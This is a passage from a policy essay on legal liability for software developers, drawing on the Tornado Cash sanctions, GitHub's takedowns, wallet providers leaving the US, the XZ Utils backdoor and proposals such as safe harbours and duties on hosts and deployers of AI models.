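The companies that process transactions reacted less consistently. On Ethereum, "builders" choose which transactions go into each block, or batch, of the public record. Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the listing. But after Judge Pitman upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began leaving those transactions out. By then, two builders were producing more than half of the blocks that still included them. A clear ruling apparently changed these companies' behaviour more than the listing had.

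All this evidence concerns a ban that applied to users. A rule that only made developers pay damages would leave users free to keep using the software, so it would probably have a much smaller direct effect on them.

### Did programmers and code hosts pull back?

After the listing, the code-sharing site GitHub removed the main copy of the Tornado Cash code and the accounts of its primary developers, according to the digital rights group EFF. Forkast reports that GitHub did so out of concern that even hosting the code might break the sanctions. GitHub later restored the code in read-only form. The Treasury had not banned publishing the code, so the removal is good evidence that a host will remove lawful material when the rules are unclear.

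The criminal cases also affected companies that had not been accused and did not hold their users' money. In April 2024, days after the arrests of Samourai Wallet's founders, the company behind the privacy-focused Wasabi Wallet blocked American users, as The Block's *zkSNACKs blocks U.S. users from Wasabi Wallet and other services* (2024) reports. ACINQ, which makes the Phoenix bitcoin wallet, announced that it would leave American app stores. According to Unchained, ACINQ said recent announcements by US authorities had made it unclear whether self-custodial wallet providers could count as money services businesses.

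It is much harder to show that people stopped writing software. Electric Capital's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) found that the American share of cryptocurrency developers had fallen by 51% since 2015, to 19%. Electric Capital, which invests in the industry, blames a lack of clear policy. But it knew the locations of only about 110,000 of the 366,000 developers it counted. A falling share may also just mean that the industry grew faster elsewhere. Fortune's *The American crypto industry hangs in the balance* (2023) reports that the share had been falling for five years, so the decline began well before the Tornado Cash listing.

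*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) measured contributions more directly, but for a different kind of sanction. GitHub restricted its services in Iran from July 2019 to January 2021. Of the 5,743 Iranian developers sampled, 34% stopped contributing during that time, and about 96% of those developers later resumed.

The return rate is almost certainly too high because the researchers left out anyone with no contributions in 2022, which would exclude most people who had quit for good. The restrictions also depended on where developers lived, so the study is weak evidence of how they would respond to liability for the software they write. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of contributions to privacy software after the Tornado Cash sanctions.

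### Narrower proposals

One compromise would hold developers liable only for the parts of their software they built for misuse, much as Judge Tigar focused on NVIDIA's download scripts. This would protect people who publish general tools and be fairly easy to follow. But it would excuse a company that published a very dangerous general-purpose model without testing it, because the company didn't make it dangerous deliberately.

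Legislators could instead tie duties to continuing control over the software. The owner of a website would have to act on a credible report of crime, while the author of an immutable contract would not. No one would have to do more than they can, but like *Van Loon*, this rule would give people an incentive to give up control. A duty to take care when releasing software would reduce that incentive.

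The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) has discussed a safe harbour for open models, based on certification and testing, that would protect developers from some claims if their models passed agreed tests before release. The tests would need regular updates and would have to cover a copy of the model whose safeguards the testers had removed. Choi notes that experts disagree about whether a safe harbour for software can avoid shielding careless companies from responsibility.

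Other proposals would put duties on the businesses that use or host the software rather than on its author. Sharma (2023) argues that companies building on open-source code often fail to take basic precautions, although they are among its main beneficiaries. These companies can also test the software for their own purpose, which its author may not know.

Choi replies that companies cannot realistically inspect everything. He cites an industry estimate that the average Java application relies on 148 outside components, which together change about 1,500 times a year. This objection is weaker for AI, because a start-up may build its whole product on one or two models and can test how they behave.

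Choi also wants sites such as GitHub to make contributors easier to trace. That would help victims, but it could deter people who have good reasons to write privacy software anonymously. If hosts also had to pay for harmful code, many would probably remove anything controversial, as GitHub did in 2022. A duty to act on specific, well-supported complaints would be safer than general liability for everything users upload.

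### If the developer is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay

Each proposal has to deal with developers whom a court cannot easily reach.

| Proposal | Anonymous developer | Developer abroad | Developer who cannot pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence or strict liability | Nobody to sue | The victim may win but be unable to collect | The victim goes unpaid |
| Compulsory insurance | Can ignore the requirement | Works if the developer needs access to the local market | The insurer pays, up to the policy's limit |
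| Liability only for parts built for misuse | Nobody to sue, though a host can remove the part | As for negligence | The victim goes unpaid |
| Duties tied to continuing control | Police may be able to trace a server or website | The authorities can try to block the service | A court can order changes, but the victim goes unpaid |
| Safe harbour after testing | Has little reason to apply | Attractive only to developers who fear local lawsuits | May be unable to afford the tests |
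| Duties on hosts and deployers | The host can remove the software, and the deployer can pay | The same, if the host or deployer is local | The host or deployer can pay |

Imposing duties on hosts and deployers works best here, but it cannot help when a criminal runs a downloaded model at home. A public fund could compensate the victims in such cases, no matter who wrote the software. If AI companies paid into the fund according to how dangerous their models were, they would still have some reason to be careful, although careful companies would pay for some of the harm caused by careless ones.

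An attack on XZ Utils, a data compression tool used on hundreds of millions of computers, shows how liability could fall on the wrong person. Lasse Collin maintained the tool alone and without pay. From 2021, someone using the name "JiaT75" gained his trust by making useful contributions, while other accounts pressed him to hand over control. Collin gave in, and in February 2024 JiaT75 added a hidden way to break into computers. An engineer, Andres Freund, noticed it before it spread widely.

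Investigators have not publicly identified the attacker. If the code had reached hospitals and banks, Collin, an overworked volunteer whom the attacker had also deceived, would have been the easiest person to sue. Under Choi's gross negligence standard he would probably have owed nothing, and the victims would have had to seek compensation from the companies that distributed his code.
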